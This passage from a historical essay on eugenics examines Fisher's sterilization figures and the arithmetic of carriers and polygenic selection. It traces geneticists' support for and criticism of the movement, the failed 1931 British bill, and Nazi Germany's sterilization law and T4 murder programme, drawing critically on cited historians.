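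Sir Bernard Mallet, the Society's president, valued the figure partly for its effect on doctors. He asked Fisher for a longer pamphlet with "a mathematical formula or two" that would be "rather difficult to understand". The doctors were not impressed. Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, reported that very few of the 2,500 inmates of one institution had parents whom a doctor could certify as defective. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold called Fisher's figure an "absurdity". He estimated that about one certified person in twenty had parents who were also certified. On that estimate, sterilizing certified people could prevent at most about 5 per cent of cases, and a voluntary scheme fewer.

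Tredgold's estimate is hard to reconcile with the model behind the 17 per cent. Under Punnett's assumptions, 19 per cent of affected children would have at least one affected parent. Some of the parents in Tredgold's cases may have had the condition but never been certified, since the certification law dated only from 1913. People with the condition may also have had fewer children than the model assumed. In either case, a programme that relied on certificates could not have produced the reduction the Society advertised.

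By October 1930 Fisher was complaining that most of the Society's committee would be afraid to mention his result. Carlos Blacker, the Society's general secretary, wrote that Fisher now described it as an academic calculation, meant only to correct the misuse of Punnett's article. The next edition of the Society's pamphlet left the number out. The House of Commons rejected the sterilization bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89. Aylward and McGuire point out that historians have since misread the 17 per cent figure. Richard Evans took it for the share of the British population that Fisher considered defective, and John Macnicol took it for the share of defective people who owed their condition to heredity.

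### Why many geneticists still favoured sterilization

Punnett and Fisher both understood the arithmetic of carriers, and both remained eugenicists. The Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* reports that most geneticists still believed affected people should not have children, even though the Hardy–Weinberg rule showed that sterilization would do little to reduce feeblemindedness. The debate over carriers therefore fits badly with a once-conventional account, described by the historian Diane Paul, in which support for eugenics eroded as genetics became more sophisticated and exposed its technical flaws.

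They could hold this view without a mathematical error, because the formula gives only the size of a reduction, not whether it is worth having. Fisher counted "public expenditure and personal misery" as the burden that sterilization would reduce. If a geneticist thought the operation did the patient very little harm, even a 5 per cent reduction could seem worthwhile. Fisher thought the harm was slight, and once told a clergyman that sterilization was less mutilating than having a tooth out.

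Others saw that sterilization would also prevent the births of unaffected children. In a British medical debate, *Sterilization of the Unfit*, a doctor named Morison quoted figures that only a third of the children in mentally defective families were defective, so preventing 100 cases would also mean preventing the births of 200 normal children. The ratio is worse on the assumptions Punnett and Fisher shared, under which an affected person with a randomly chosen partner would have nine unaffected children for every affected one.

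The large number of carriers could even be used to argue for going further. Barker (1989), in *The Biology of Stupidity*, quotes the zoologist Shull, who suggested in 1938 that the United States should investigate the family histories of would-be immigrants "before they set sail", to find those who might carry a recessive defect. Applied consistently, this policy would have caught many people whom eugenicists admired. Goddard's respectable Kallikaks would probably have been among them, since Barker puts the chance that none of the soldier's seven legitimate children inherited his recessive gene at one in 128.

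American sterilization never came close to the scale that the calculations assumed. At a rate of 3 per 1,000, the United States would have had about 400,000 affected people in 1940 alone. The states sterilized between 60,000 and 70,000 people over several decades, and some of them had no inherited condition.

### When many genes are involved

The single-gene premise was wrong for most of the people the laws covered. In 1925 the geneticist T. H. Morgan, whom Allen quotes, called it "extravagant" to claim one Mendelian factor for feeblemindedness before anyone had defined the condition's limits or determined how many physical defects could produce it. In 1936 a committee of neurologists under Abraham Myerson argued similarly that the various psychoses were too different to share a single cause.

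Most differences in intelligence are polygenic, and breeders use a formula to predict how such a trait responds to selection. The change in the average from one generation to the next equals the trait's heritability multiplied by the selection differential, which is the gap between the average of those who become parents and that of the whole population.

IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of people average about 60. If none of them had children, the average of the remaining 99 per cent would be about 100.4. If the heritability of IQ is 0.5, half of that 0.4-point difference, or 0.2 points, would appear in the next generation, and raising the average by one point would take five generations. American scores rose by about three points per decade in the twentieth century without any selection.

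On the same assumptions, the number of people with very low scores would fall by roughly 7 per cent in the first generation, a much larger proportional change than in the average. The real effect would probably be smaller, because many people with severe disabilities already have no children, and because such disabilities often result from an injury or a rare single gene.

However, selection can have a large effect when it is applied to enough people. Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth of the population from having children would raise the average by about 1.5 points per generation. In the United States of 1940, that would have meant sterilizing some 13 million people, close to the 15 million proposed in 1914. Fraser Roberts and Slater (1948), in *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics*, used the contrast to defend a different kind of eugenics. They agreed that even laws as severe as Nazi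 Germany's would have "remarkably little effect" on recessive conditions below a certain level, but they thought that conquerors from Mars could breed humanity into a world of first-class honours graduates, or into a world of morons, in quite a few generations.

Fraser Roberts and Slater were right that a trait influenced by many genes can respond to selection applied to every birth. But the Martians would need far more control over who had children than any sterilization law provided, and they would also have to know what they wanted. Fraser Roberts and Slater recognized this second difficulty when they discussed temperament. They thought a society needed rebels as well as docile people, and that a gene's effect depended on which others it was combined with. They concluded that nobody yet knew enough, or was sure enough of the aim, to improve human personality by breeding.

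### The Colchester Survey and a real recessive condition

In 1938 the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published a study of 1,280 patients with intellectual disabilities, usually called the Colchester Survey. He found many different causes rather than a single hereditary defect. Some patients had Down syndrome, which he had already linked to the mother's age. Most of the patients' parents were unaffected.

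Unaffected parents don't rule out a genetic cause, since recessive conditions usually appear in children whose parents are unaffected. But whatever the cause, sterilizing people like Penrose's patients could prevent few cases in the next generation, because most of the people affected would again have parents outside the institutions.

Penrose later examined phenylketonuria, a condition that is recessive, as eugenicists had assumed feeblemindedness was. People with phenylketonuria cannot properly process phenylalanine, a component of ordinary protein, and without treatment most develop a severe intellectual disability. *Phenylketonuria* (Penrose, 1946) gathered reports on 203 families with an affected child, and only two of the 406 parents had the condition.

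About one person in 50,000 in Britain had phenylketonuria, so roughly one in 100 was a carrier. Removing the gene would have required sterilizing 1 per cent of the normal population, if anyone could have identified them. Penrose wrote that "only a lunatic would advocate such a procedure". Sterilizing only the patients would have achieved almost nothing, because they already had very few children even without a law. Out of more than 500 reported cases, Penrose knew of only three families in which an affected person had had children. Even if patients had had as many children as other people, sterilizing all of them would have taken about 93 generations to halve the number of cases.

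The decline of cousin marriage did more than sterilization to reduce recessive conditions. Cousins are more likely than strangers to carry the same rare variant, and Penrose found that the parents of patients with phenylketonuria were first cousins far more often than other couples. Fraser Roberts and Slater, citing the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, argued that the decline of inbreeding over the previous century must have greatly lowered the frequency of recessive defects. However, this decline had not removed the genes, which would slowly accumulate over many generations until the conditions were as common as before.

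Since the 1950s doctors have treated phenylketonuria with a diet low in phenylalanine, which prevents most of the damage if the child starts it soon after birth. Penrose had been cautious about expecting anything like a cure, although he knew that a protein-free diet briefly stopped patients from excreting the abnormal acid. Morgan had made the more general point in 1932 that people could have tried to breed for resistance to cholera or tuberculosis but had found quicker ways to deal with these diseases.

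### Schizophrenia in Germany after the war

The closest thing to a test of mass sterilization comes from Germany, where the Nazi government sterilized or killed a large share of the people with schizophrenia. German psychiatrists already had reason to doubt that the illness was inherited in a simple way. Ernst Rüdin had looked for Mendelian inheritance and found the diagnosis in 5 per cent of the children in his sample, while a simple recessive gene should have produced 25 per cent. According to *'Almost nothing is firmly established'*, the result did not change his views.

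Torrey and Yolken (2009), in *Psychiatric Genocide*, estimate that 220,000 to 269,500 people with schizophrenia were victims of the programme, or 73 to 100 per cent of everyone with the illness. In the post-war studies they compared, prevalence (the number of people living with the illness) was low, as expected after so many killings, but incidence (the number who newly fell ill each year) was unexpectedly high. Psychiatric News reports that the first post-war study of incidence, in Mannheim in 1965, found 53.6 new cases per 100,000 people, two to three times the rates used for comparison.

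This is strong evidence against the belief that removing the patients would remove the disease. It is much weaker evidence of how far the programme changed the next generation's risk. Haefner (2010), in *Comment on E.F. Torrey and R.H. Yolken*, objects that the German data do not permit reliable comparisons. Mannheim was one city, and psychiatrists in different countries diagnosed schizophrenia differently, so Mannheim's high rate may partly reflect a broader definition.

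The dates are also a problem. Schizophrenia usually begins between the late teens and the mid-thirties, so many of the people who fell ill in Mannheim in 1965 were born before the killing started, and some before compulsory sterilization began in 1934. Their parents could have had them before being sterilized or killed.

Torrey and Yolken took the high incidence as a sign that factors other than genes are important in schizophrenia. Such factors may be important, but the German figures would look much the same if genes accounted for most of the risk. Later research has found that schizophrenia is strongly heritable and that very many genetic variants influence it, each by a small amount. People who never become ill carry most of those variants, and the programme left them alone. Even if it had prevented every patient from having children, new cases might have fallen by only a few per cent,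 far too little to detect by comparing one German city with studies from other countries.

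## The geneticists who supported eugenics and those who broke with it

American geneticists founded the journal *Genetics* in 1916, and every member of its first editorial board supported eugenics at some point. Ludmerer, in *Genetics and American Society*, names Thomas Hunt Morgan, William Castle, Edward East, Herbert Jennings and Raymond Pearl among them. In 1913 Pearl told Davenport that hardly any other subject would benefit as much from international cooperation as eugenics, but he and the other four later criticized the movement in print.

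Students also learned about eugenics in class. Selden, in *Eugenics Popularization*, counts 376 American college courses that covered it by 1928, with about 20,000 students, or roughly one college student in fifty. School textbooks probably reached far more people, and Selden reports that most high school science texts published between 1914 and 1948 presented eugenics as legitimate science. According to Textbook History, a website that tracks 126 school and college biology textbooks, the subject stayed in them much longer than people usually assume. Textbooks are better evidence of what pupils learned than of what researchers believed, since publishers often keep old material.

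*Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) is the best account of the British case. The first two presidents of the Genetics Society, founded in 1919 as the Genetical Society, were eugenicists: the former prime minister Arthur Balfour and Reginald Punnett. Both had spoken at the first International Eugenics Congress in London in 1912, where Punnett said that feeblemindedness followed Mendel's rules strictly. In 1927 five people who belonged to both the Genetical Society and the Eugenics Society, including Ronald Fisher, wrote to the geneticists asking them to join the Eugenics Society. The two societies' leaders had close ties, but only four geneticists had joined by the next month.

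*Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics* (Morgan 2024), a thesis by a doctor who shares the geneticist's name, argues that there was never a scientific consensus behind eugenics. Open criticism began early. Heron attacked the American pedigrees in 1913, and in 1916 the anthropologist Franz Boas complained that eugenicists had made "Nature not nurture" a dogma without first finding out which traits were inherited. But critics of the research often supported the programme. According to Allen, Alexander Carr-Saunders published a long critique in 1914 that accused eugenicists of overlooking the environment. In 1927 he was one of the five who signed the letter to the geneticists. Most geneticists who wrote on the subject before the mid-1920s seem to have thought that improving human heredity was a worthy aim, but they never agreed that Davenport's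 evidence was sound.

### What the critics objected to

William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, wanted to keep it separate from eugenics. He sympathized with the eugenicists' aim, and in 1909 he predicted that some communities would soon apply genetics to their own populations, but he never joined the Eugenics Society. When he gave its annual lecture in 1921, he compared alliances between pure and applied science to the mating of spiders, in which the female is apt to eat the male. He was trying to protect genetics, and his argument left out the people whom eugenicists wanted to confine or sterilize.

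T. H. Morgan objected to the evidence for eugenics. He bred fruit flies, whose traits he could define exactly and whose matings he could control, and he saw that eugenicists could do neither with people. He complained that nobody had defined feeblemindedness, and in 1925 he argued that the famous pedigrees of degenerate families confused biological inheritance with social inheritance. The families had lived in conditions that might "swamp a family of average persons", so parents could have passed on crime and drunkenness by example. He thought that until someone separated the two kinds of inheritance, students of heredity should recommend attention to social causes before "more elimination".

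In a 1927 article in The American Mercury, Pearl attacked eugenic propaganda. He wrote that eugenicists who preached that superior people have superior children were contradicting well-established genetics, and that it was "high time that eugenics cleaned house". He was right that the claim fails as a rule about families, but it is partly true of averages, so his argument was stronger against the propaganda than against selection itself.

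Hermann Muller, who had shown that X-rays cause mutations, made a socialist argument at the third eugenics congress in New York in 1932 that society had to equalize conditions before it could select for better genes. As long as some children grew up poor and others rich, he said, nobody could tell which of them had the better genes, and selection would mostly reward people who were already privileged. This was a strong objection to the eugenics of the time, but Muller remained a committed eugenicist and later promoted sperm banks.

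In Britain the zoologist Lancelot Hogben and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane attacked the movement's class bias. In 1931 Hogben described the Eugenics Society as a home of "ancestor worship, anti-Semitism, colour prejudice, anti-feminism, snobbery". Haldane had pointed out in 1924 that many of its members opposed measures to help poor children at the expense of the rich. He called it a curious policy to fight the evils of inequality by keeping the inequality. Yet in the same essay he worried that muddled thinking would deprive democracies of the benefits of well-managed eugenics.

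Lionel Penrose, a Quaker doctor, rejected eugenics itself. In a prize essay of 1934 he argued that no group of experts could decide which traits were desirable, because a trait that is harmful in one environment may be useful in another. In 1949 he teased the Eugenics Society about its fear that the poor were having too many children, telling its members that if biological fitness means surviving and reproducing, then "the superiority of the infertile intellectuals is illusory". By 1951 the Society's leaders regarded his public statements as just about their most serious problem.

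In 1945 Penrose succeeded Fisher as Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London, a title that embarrassed him. He renamed the department's journal, Annals of Eugenics, in 1954, and by 1963 he had also removed "eugenics" from the department's name, although officials feared that altering Galton's bequest would cause legal trouble.

### Why public criticism came late

Before about 1925 geneticists tended to express their doubts in letters, so the public could reasonably assume that they approved of eugenics. T. H. Morgan resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association in 1915 because it was claiming more than it could justify, but he told only Davenport. Ludmerer found that in late 1923 Jennings, Pearl and several others began writing to one another about the immigration bill, alarmed that it rested on prejudice. Jennings recalculated Laughlin's figures in time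 for the debate, but most of the others spoke out too late to affect the vote. Allen thinks the quotas and Buck v. Bell led more critics to speak publicly, because they showed that bad science was shaping policy.

Money probably influenced what geneticists said about eugenics. Morgan suggests that some did not want to offend funders who favoured it, though this is hard to prove from their silence. Support for eugenics could help a career. During the First World War the eugenicists' society paid the young Fisher £100 a year, plus his train fares, for a quarter of his working time, and he wrote some of his most important early papers in its offices. But a scientist could criticize eugenics and keep his job. Oscar Riddle worked in Davenport's laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor from 1913 to 1945, even though he told a race-betterment conference in 1928 that the conditions in which a gene operates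 matter as much as the gene.

The Genetical Society was cautious about publicly contradicting Nazi claims about heredity. In May 1934 The Times quoted a Nazi official who defined a Jew as anyone with more than 10 per cent of Jewish blood. E. C. Richardson, a rabbit breeder who belonged to the society, asked it to state publicly that inheritance does not work by percentages of blood. Haldane, then its president, publicly opposed the Nazis and supported refugee scholars, but he replied that splitting the society would do more harm than a protest would do good. At the annual meeting Richardson moved to let the committee comment on questions of heredity raised in the press, but the members rejected the motion by ten votes to five.

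Many critics of eugenics also wanted a better version of it. In August 1939, as geneticists met for their international congress in Edinburgh, Muller drew up a statement that became known as the Geneticists' Manifesto. The signatories included Haldane, Hogben and Julian Huxley, but not Penrose. They argued that nobody could compare people's genetic worth without roughly equal opportunities, and they rejected the idea that any race or class had a monopoly on good genes. They also called for economic security for parents and legal birth control. But they still proposed to improve the population, as the headline of *Plan for Improving Population Drawn by Famed Geneticists* (Science News, 1939) indicates. They wanted to select for health, intelligence and fellow feeling, and hoped that within a few generations everyone might regard genius as a birthright.

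### Two American verdicts

The American Neurological Association's committee on sterilization, chaired by Abraham Myerson, published its report in 1936. The committee singled out Davenport and his colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor for criticism, and judged much of the research on inherited mental illness "entirely invalid". It argued that a gene's effects depend on other genes and the environment, so investigators who could not run breeding experiments had little hope of tracing behaviour to single genes. The committee still accepted eugenic sterilization, but recommended that it be voluntary and limited to selected cases.

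The Carnegie Institution had known about the problems at Cold Spring Harbor for much longer. In 1923 its president, John Merriam, privately asked T. H. Morgan, Pearl and other geneticists about the work under Davenport, and all of them called it mostly second or third rate. In 1930 Merriam sent a visiting committee to the Eugenics Record Office, and the committee criticized the Office's reliance on field workers' subjective judgements. A second review in 1935 found that the Office was still collecting masses of material that hardly anyone used, and called its filing "a futile system for indexing".

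Carnegie did not close the Office until 1939, sixteen years after Merriam first asked for advice. By then Davenport had retired and Laughlin was ill with epilepsy, one of the grounds for sterilization in his own model law. Allen finds it hard to imagine that scientific criticism played no part in the closure, but he cannot show how much it mattered. Other institutions were also slow to change. Lockhart and Satya-Murti point out in *Promoting early 20th century American eugenics under the guise of science* that the *Journal of Heredity* was still printing a favourable account of Germany's sterilization courts in December 1935.

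### Who stopped the British bill

In Britain a surgeon who sterilized someone for eugenic reasons risked prosecution for wounding, even if the patient agreed. The Eugenics Society therefore needed a new law for a voluntary scheme. In July 1931 Archibald Church, a Labour MP, asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce such a bill and lost by nearly two to one.

Geneticists deserve little credit for this defeat. Fisher had campaigned for the bill, and the Genetical Society had stayed silent. The potato geneticist Redcliffe Salaman complained in The Times in September 1930 that his colleagues had been wrong to hold themselves "rather sternly aloof" from the eugenicists. Hogben did not publish his main attack on eugenics until the year of the vote, and Penrose published the Colchester Survey seven years later. Doctors such as Tredgold, who had challenged Fisher's numbers, probably did more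 to weaken the Eugenics Society's case.

The Catholic Church opposed sterilization on principle. In an encyclical of December 1930, Pope Pius XI declared that governments had no direct power over the bodies of innocent people. This argument did not depend on genetics, so better pedigree data could not have refuted it. Its drawback was that the Church condemned sterilization even for people who wanted it.

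Catholics were a small minority in Britain and could not have defeated the bill alone. But Labour was the largest party in the Commons, and many people in the labour movement suspected that sterilization would be used mainly on the poor. Church gave them grounds for suspicion by telling the House that he saw a voluntary law as a first step towards a compulsory one. His chief opponent in the debate was a Labour MP who was a doctor and a Catholic.

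Labour was not united, however. Church himself belonged to the party, and Haldane (1938) noted in *Heredity and Politics* that an English council of Labour women had recently voted for sterilizing "defectives". Social democrats in Denmark and Sweden helped pass sterilization laws. Catholic opposition was more consistent. It helped defeat bills in several American states, and in Canada, largely Protestant Alberta passed a law in 1928 while Catholic Quebec never did. The British bill probably failed because several groups opposed it for different reasons, and they did not have to win the scientific argument to defeat it.

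### The argument over Ronald Fisher

In 2020 Fisher's views on race and eugenics became publicly controversial. Walter Bodmer, a former student of Fisher's, and several other scientists replied the next year in Heredity, the Genetics Society's journal, which Fisher had co-founded. They argued that his eugenic ideas did not outweigh his enormous contributions to science, and that people should learn from the history instead of dishonouring him. Critics called the article a defence of his eugenics. The controversy led the Society and the journal's editors to commission the historical review by Aylward and colleagues.

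The review argues that eugenics was central to Fisher's science, though it doesn't dispute his achievements. It also argues that his example disproves the comforting idea that only cranks believed in eugenics. Some historians go further and say that his eugenic aims shaped even his technical work, such as his 1918 method for dividing the variation in a trait among its causes. They may be right about his motives, but those don't determine whether the method works. Penrose later used the same method against eugenics, arguing that a slight improvement in children's surroundings could easily outweigh any genetic effect of the poor having larger families.

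Fisher's conduct after the war is harder to separate from his politics. In 1948 he wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a German geneticist who had worked under the Nazis. Fisher said he too would have supported the Nazis in von Verschuer's position, because he was sure they had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock".

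## Germany: from sterilization to killing, 1920–1945

An American court at Nuremberg sentenced Karl Brandt, one of Hitler's doctors, to death, partly for organizing the murder of disabled patients. Fisher wrote his reference for von Verschuer a year later. Between 1934 and 1945 German surgeons sterilized 360,000 to 400,000 people by force, and a second programme, begun in 1939, killed about 250,000. The two programmes shared many supporters but rested on different arguments and chose their victims by different criteria, although people often treat the killing as the natural continuation of the sterilization.

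### Racial hygiene and "life unworthy of life"

German eugenicists called their subject racial hygiene, a term the doctor Alfred Ploetz introduced in an 1895 book. The book sketched a utopia in which the state would strictly control births and doctors would kill feeble or deformed newborns. In Bailer and Wetzel's collection *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust* (2019), the historian Regula Argast traces some of Ploetz's ideas to Zurich, where the psychiatrist August Forel showed him alcoholic and syphilitic patients as examples of degeneration. German psychiatrists were more cautious at first. Around 1905, when their Swiss colleagues endorsed sterilizing some mental patients, the German professional association rejected the idea because nobody had properly investigated whether mental illness was inherited.

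The botanist Erwin Baur, the anthropologist Eugen Fischer and the doctor Fritz Lenz published the standard German textbook in 1921. It combined a competent account of Mendelian genetics with claims about the mental traits of races, and students had little reason to trust the racial claims less than the genetics. In 1931 Lenz wrote that National Socialism offered the best chance of getting laws based on heredity.

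The best-known German argument for killing patients came from outside this movement. In 1920, just after Germany had lost the First World War, the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living*, which asked whether some lives had "permanently lost all value" for the people living them and for society. According to Lifton's *The Nazi Doctors*, Binding wanted a panel of a doctor, a psychiatrist and a lawyer to judge each case, and he would have let patients who had agreed to die change their minds at any time. Hoche described people with severe brain damage or intellectual disabilities as mentally dead and called them "human ballast". He compared Germany to a difficult expedition that needed everyone's full strength.

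This argument did not depend on heredity. It could justify killing a man with brain damage from an accident, which his children would not inherit, but not a healthy carrier of a recessive gene. Eugenicists had little reason to kill patients who were locked away and unlikely to have children. The two lines of thought overlapped on infants, however. T4-Denkmal's *The debate about the »annihilation of life unworthy of life«* notes that racial hygienists discussed killing disabled infants to improve heredity. Brody and Cooper, in *Binding and Hoche's "Life Unworthy of Life"*, find that parts of the 1920 essay foreshadow Nazi thinking and other parts contradict what the Nazis did.

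### The law of July 1933

Hitler's cabinet passed a sterilization law less than six months after he came to power. The *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933), in the Virginia Holocaust Museum's translation, lists eight conditions as grounds for sterilization: congenital feeblemindedness, schizophrenia, manic depression, hereditary epilepsy, Huntington's chorea, hereditary blindness, hereditary deafness and serious hereditary malformation. The courts could also order it for severe alcoholism.

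The law's first sentence allowed sterilization if a person's children would very probably have serious hereditary defects. The next sentence weakened this test by counting anyone with a listed condition as hereditarily ill, so a court could order sterilization on the diagnosis alone. Huntington's chorea came closest to justifying this, because each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting the single dominant gene that causes it. But its symptoms usually appear in middle age, after most people have had their children. Later studies put the risk of schizophrenia for a child with one affected parent at roughly one in ten.

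Patients could apply for their own sterilization, but public health doctors and the heads of institutions could also apply for it without the patient's consent. Regulations required doctors to report anyone they thought had a listed condition. Unlike Virginia's Act, the German law covered people living at home as well as those in institutions.

A Hereditary Health Court consisted of a judge and two doctors, one of them an expert in eugenics. It met in private and decided by majority vote, so the doctors could outvote the judge. Medical witnesses had to testify about their patients regardless of confidentiality. A patient had a month to appeal to a higher court, and no surgeon could operate in the meantime. After that, the police could force the patient to have the operation. A doctor who had applied for a sterilization could neither sit on the case nor perform the operation. This rule separated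 the roles better than Virginia had in Carrie Buck's case, but the court's members still assumed that the listed conditions were hereditary.

In 1934 the courts received about 84,600 cases, and surgeons sterilized about 62,400 people, roughly as many as all the American states sterilized over several decades. Nearly 4,000 people appealed that year, and about nine in ten lost. By comparison, in the Swiss canton of Vaud, which had passed Europe's first sterilization law in 1928, the authorities approved only 187 of 378 applications.

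Estimates of deaths from the operations are less reliable. Paul Weindling, another historian in Bailer and Wetzel, gives 4,500 women and 5,000 men, but warns that these figures need critical scrutiny. Other accounts say most of the dead were women, which is more plausible because sterilizing a woman meant opening her abdomen.

About half of the early sterilization orders were for "congenital feeblemindedness". Examiners used a printed questionnaire that asked, for example, who Bismarck was, who discovered America and what the capital of France was. Farm children who had missed a lot of school could easily fail, just as poorly schooled recruits had failed the American Army tests. Examiners also asked moral questions and considered how people lived. If someone answered well enough, a court could still find evidence of feeblemindedness in an irregular work record or, for a woman, in illegitimate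 children or a badly kept home. Even Gerhard Wagner, the head of the Nazi doctors' organization, complained that party members could be sterilized on this diagnosis.

### What came from America

American eugenicists were eager to claim credit for the German law. In 1933, Eugenical News' *Eugenical Sterilization in Germany* printed a translation of it from a text supplied by the German consul general in New York. The journal also said the statute read almost like the American model law. According to American Heritage, Marie Kopp, an American who studied the German courts, reported that the Germans had drafted their law "after careful study of the California experiment".

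The journal came from Laughlin's own office, so its claim was partly a boast. But German officials cited California's results as evidence that sterilizing thousands of people was humane and safe. *Kallmann Syndrome*, a medical history article, says that a book by Laughlin helped inspire a German sterilization plan of 1932, the year before Hitler came to power. Unlike most American laws, that plan required consent. The Nazi government made sterilization compulsory, which brought the German plan closer to Laughlin's model.

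The German law differed from Laughlin's model in naming medical conditions rather than covering the "socially inadequate" in general. The special courts were also a German creation. Ernst Rüdin, who helped design the law and wrote part of its official commentary, had studied heredity in mental patients for decades. Germans also had a nearer example in Switzerland. A 1911 hygiene exhibition in Dresden featured the sterilization of mental patients there.

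The Rockefeller Foundation helped establish the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology in Berlin, which Eugen Fischer directed. In 1937 Fischer and a colleague examined teenagers whose fathers were African or Asian, as part of a secret campaign to sterilize them. Sterilizing them was illegal even under the 1933 law, which had no provisions on race. The foundation's money strengthened scientists who later served the regime, but nobody has shown that its officers shaped the sterilization policy.

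### The murder of children and patients

Hitler told a party rally in 1929 that killing several hundred thousand of the weakest people would strengthen the German race. Ten years later his private chancellery began organizing the murder of disabled children. Brandt said at his trial that the killings started when the parents of a disabled baby asked Hitler to have the child killed. Historians still disagree about the case, and the story suited Brandt because it made the killings look like a response to parents' wishes.

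On 18 August 1939 the interior ministry ordered doctors and midwives to report disabled children under three. Midwives received two Reichsmarks for each report. Three doctors reviewed the forms and chose which children to send to special wards, where staff killed them with drug overdoses or starved them. The age limit later rose to 17. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program* estimates that at least 10,000 children died.

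Hitler authorized the adult programme in the autumn of 1939 by signing a note on his personal stationery that permitted "mercy deaths" for incurable patients. He backdated the note to 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland. It was not a law, and the justice minister did not receive a copy until August 1940. The programme was named T4 after the villa where its staff worked, at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin.

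T4 sent hospitals a questionnaire that seemed to be for statistics. It asked about patients with schizophrenia, epilepsy and other chronic disorders, those who had been in an institution for more than five years, those committed for crimes, and those who were not "of German blood". It emphasized whether the patient could work. Three doctors read each form without having to see the patient, and a senior doctor made the final decision. A single reviewer might read 3,500 forms in a month, or more than a hundred a day. The process resembled Binding's panel of three, but T4 did not require consent.

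Buses or trains took the selected patients to one of six killing centres. After a sham medical examination, a doctor gassed them with carbon monoxide in a room disguised as a shower. Their families received an urn of ashes taken from a common pile, a bill for the cremation and a death certificate that gave a false cause, in some cases appendicitis for patients whose appendix had already been removed.

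T4 recorded 70,273 deaths by the end of August 1941, when Hitler ordered a halt. In 1945, American investigators at Hartheim, the killing centre in Austria, found a statistical report with a calculation that these deaths would save more than 800 million Reichsmarks over ten years.

The halt applied mainly to the gassing of hospital patients. The killing of children continued, and doctors and nurses across the country killed adult patients by drugging and starving them until the end of the war. About 5,000 died at Grossschweidnitz in Saxony alone. The victims came to include elderly people, survivors of air raids and sick foreign labourers. T4's count does not include more than two-thirds of the estimated 250,000 deaths.

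T4 also supplied most of the German staff for Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, the camps in occupied Poland where the Nazis murdered about 1.6 million Jews. Sara Berger, also in Bailer and Wetzel, counts at least 117 men who transferred, among them former drivers, nurses and cremators. They brought the false showers and the practice of unloading victims close to the gas chambers, but used engine exhaust instead of bottled gas. Erich Bauer, who ran the gas chambers at Sobibor, said that his colleagues' earlier work had been the same, "only on a smaller scale". Berger also writes that the staff used open violence far more at the camps than at the hospitals, and did not keep up the hospitals' paperwork.

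### Did sterilization lead to killing?

Some people supported both sterilization and killing. Paul Nitsche, an early member of the German Society for Racial Hygiene, directed T4 from late 1940. Rüdin knew about the killings and refused to help hospital directors who wanted to protest against them. He also funded a study in Heidelberg that ended with the murder of at least 21 children so that researchers could examine their brains. By 1939 German doctors had spent more than five years reporting patients to the state, and many had grown used to the idea that some people were a biological burden.

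However, T4's reviewers chose whom to kill by asking whether a patient could work, which was not mainly a eugenic criterion. Sterilization courts were supposed to ask what a person might pass on, so they had most reason to pursue people young enough to have children and well enough to live at home. T4's reviewers condemned people who were too old or too ill to have children, and others whom sterilization or continued confinement already prevented from having them. Concern for the next generation alone gave no reason to kill these patients.

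Some doctors also distinguished between the two policies. Gottfried Ewald, a professor of psychiatry at Göttingen, supported sterilization but refused to take part in the killing. We don't know how many of the people T4 murdered had already been sterilized because, as Weindling points out, nobody has analysed all of the roughly 30,000 surviving files.

Historians also disagree about how much ideology mattered once the killing began. Uwe Kaminsky stresses the practical demands of the war, including the need for hospital beds. Björn Felder objects that in parts of the Baltic the occupiers starved patients, which freed beds only slowly, so he thinks they were pursuing a longer-term eugenic aim. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum concludes that the SS shot patients in Poland and the Soviet Union mainly for economic and material reasons. The motives probably varied from place to place.

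Eugenics made the killing easier to justify because doctors had learned from it to rank patients by their value to the nation. But the sterilization law did not make murder inevitable. Binding and Hoche had argued for killing thirteen years before the law, and other countries sterilized people for decades without going on to kill them.

### Sweden and the United States

Sweden's sterilization law took effect in 1935, and *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* reports that Swedish doctors could recommend sterilization without the patient's consent until 1975. Sweden performed about 63,000 sterilizations, more than Germany relative to its population, although the Swedish figure covers forty years and includes many women who wanted the operation. The number of sterilizations therefore does not explain why Germany turned to murder.

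People in the United States also argued for killing disabled children. In 1915 the Chicago surgeon Harry Haiselden publicized that he let disabled newborns die, and he later promoted the practice in a film. *Psychiatry during the Nazi era* describes a 1942 debate in the American Journal of Psychiatry in which the neurologist Foster Kennedy argued for killing severely disabled children once they were five. But Kennedy had to make his case in public, an opponent answered him in the same journal, and no American official could have carried out his proposal on the authority of a private note from the president.

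The judge Lothar Kreyssig tried to stop the transfer of patients under his court's protection. The justice minister showed him Hitler's note, and when Kreyssig refused to accept it as law, the ministry forced him to retire. Newspapers could not report the killings, so people learned of them from rumour, suspicious death notices and the smoke over the killing centres.

The war gave the government cover for the killings and a reason to want hospital beds and food. Saving money had been a motive in Virginia too, but in wartime Germany officials could save more by killing patients, and no court would stop them. Antisemitism helps explain why the regime later used T4's staff against Jews, but not why T4 murdered non-Jewish Germans. Wagner had complained that the sterilization law did not allow Jews to be sterilized simply for being Jewish. In 1940 T4 began gassing Jewish patients as a separate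 group.

Germany differed from Sweden and the United States in all these ways at once, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. Courts and a free press did not protect people from sterilization in the United States, where the Supreme Court had approved it and many newspapers supported it, but they would have made a secret programme of mass murder much harder to carry out. Protest had some effect even in Germany. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings from his pulpit, and copies of the sermon spread across the country. Hitler ordered the halt three weeks later. By then T4 had killed roughly the number of people its planners had set as a target in 1939, so the protest may not have been the only reason. After the halt, doctors continued to kill patients using methods that were easier to hide.

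## Programmes to multiply supposedly superior people, 1869–1999

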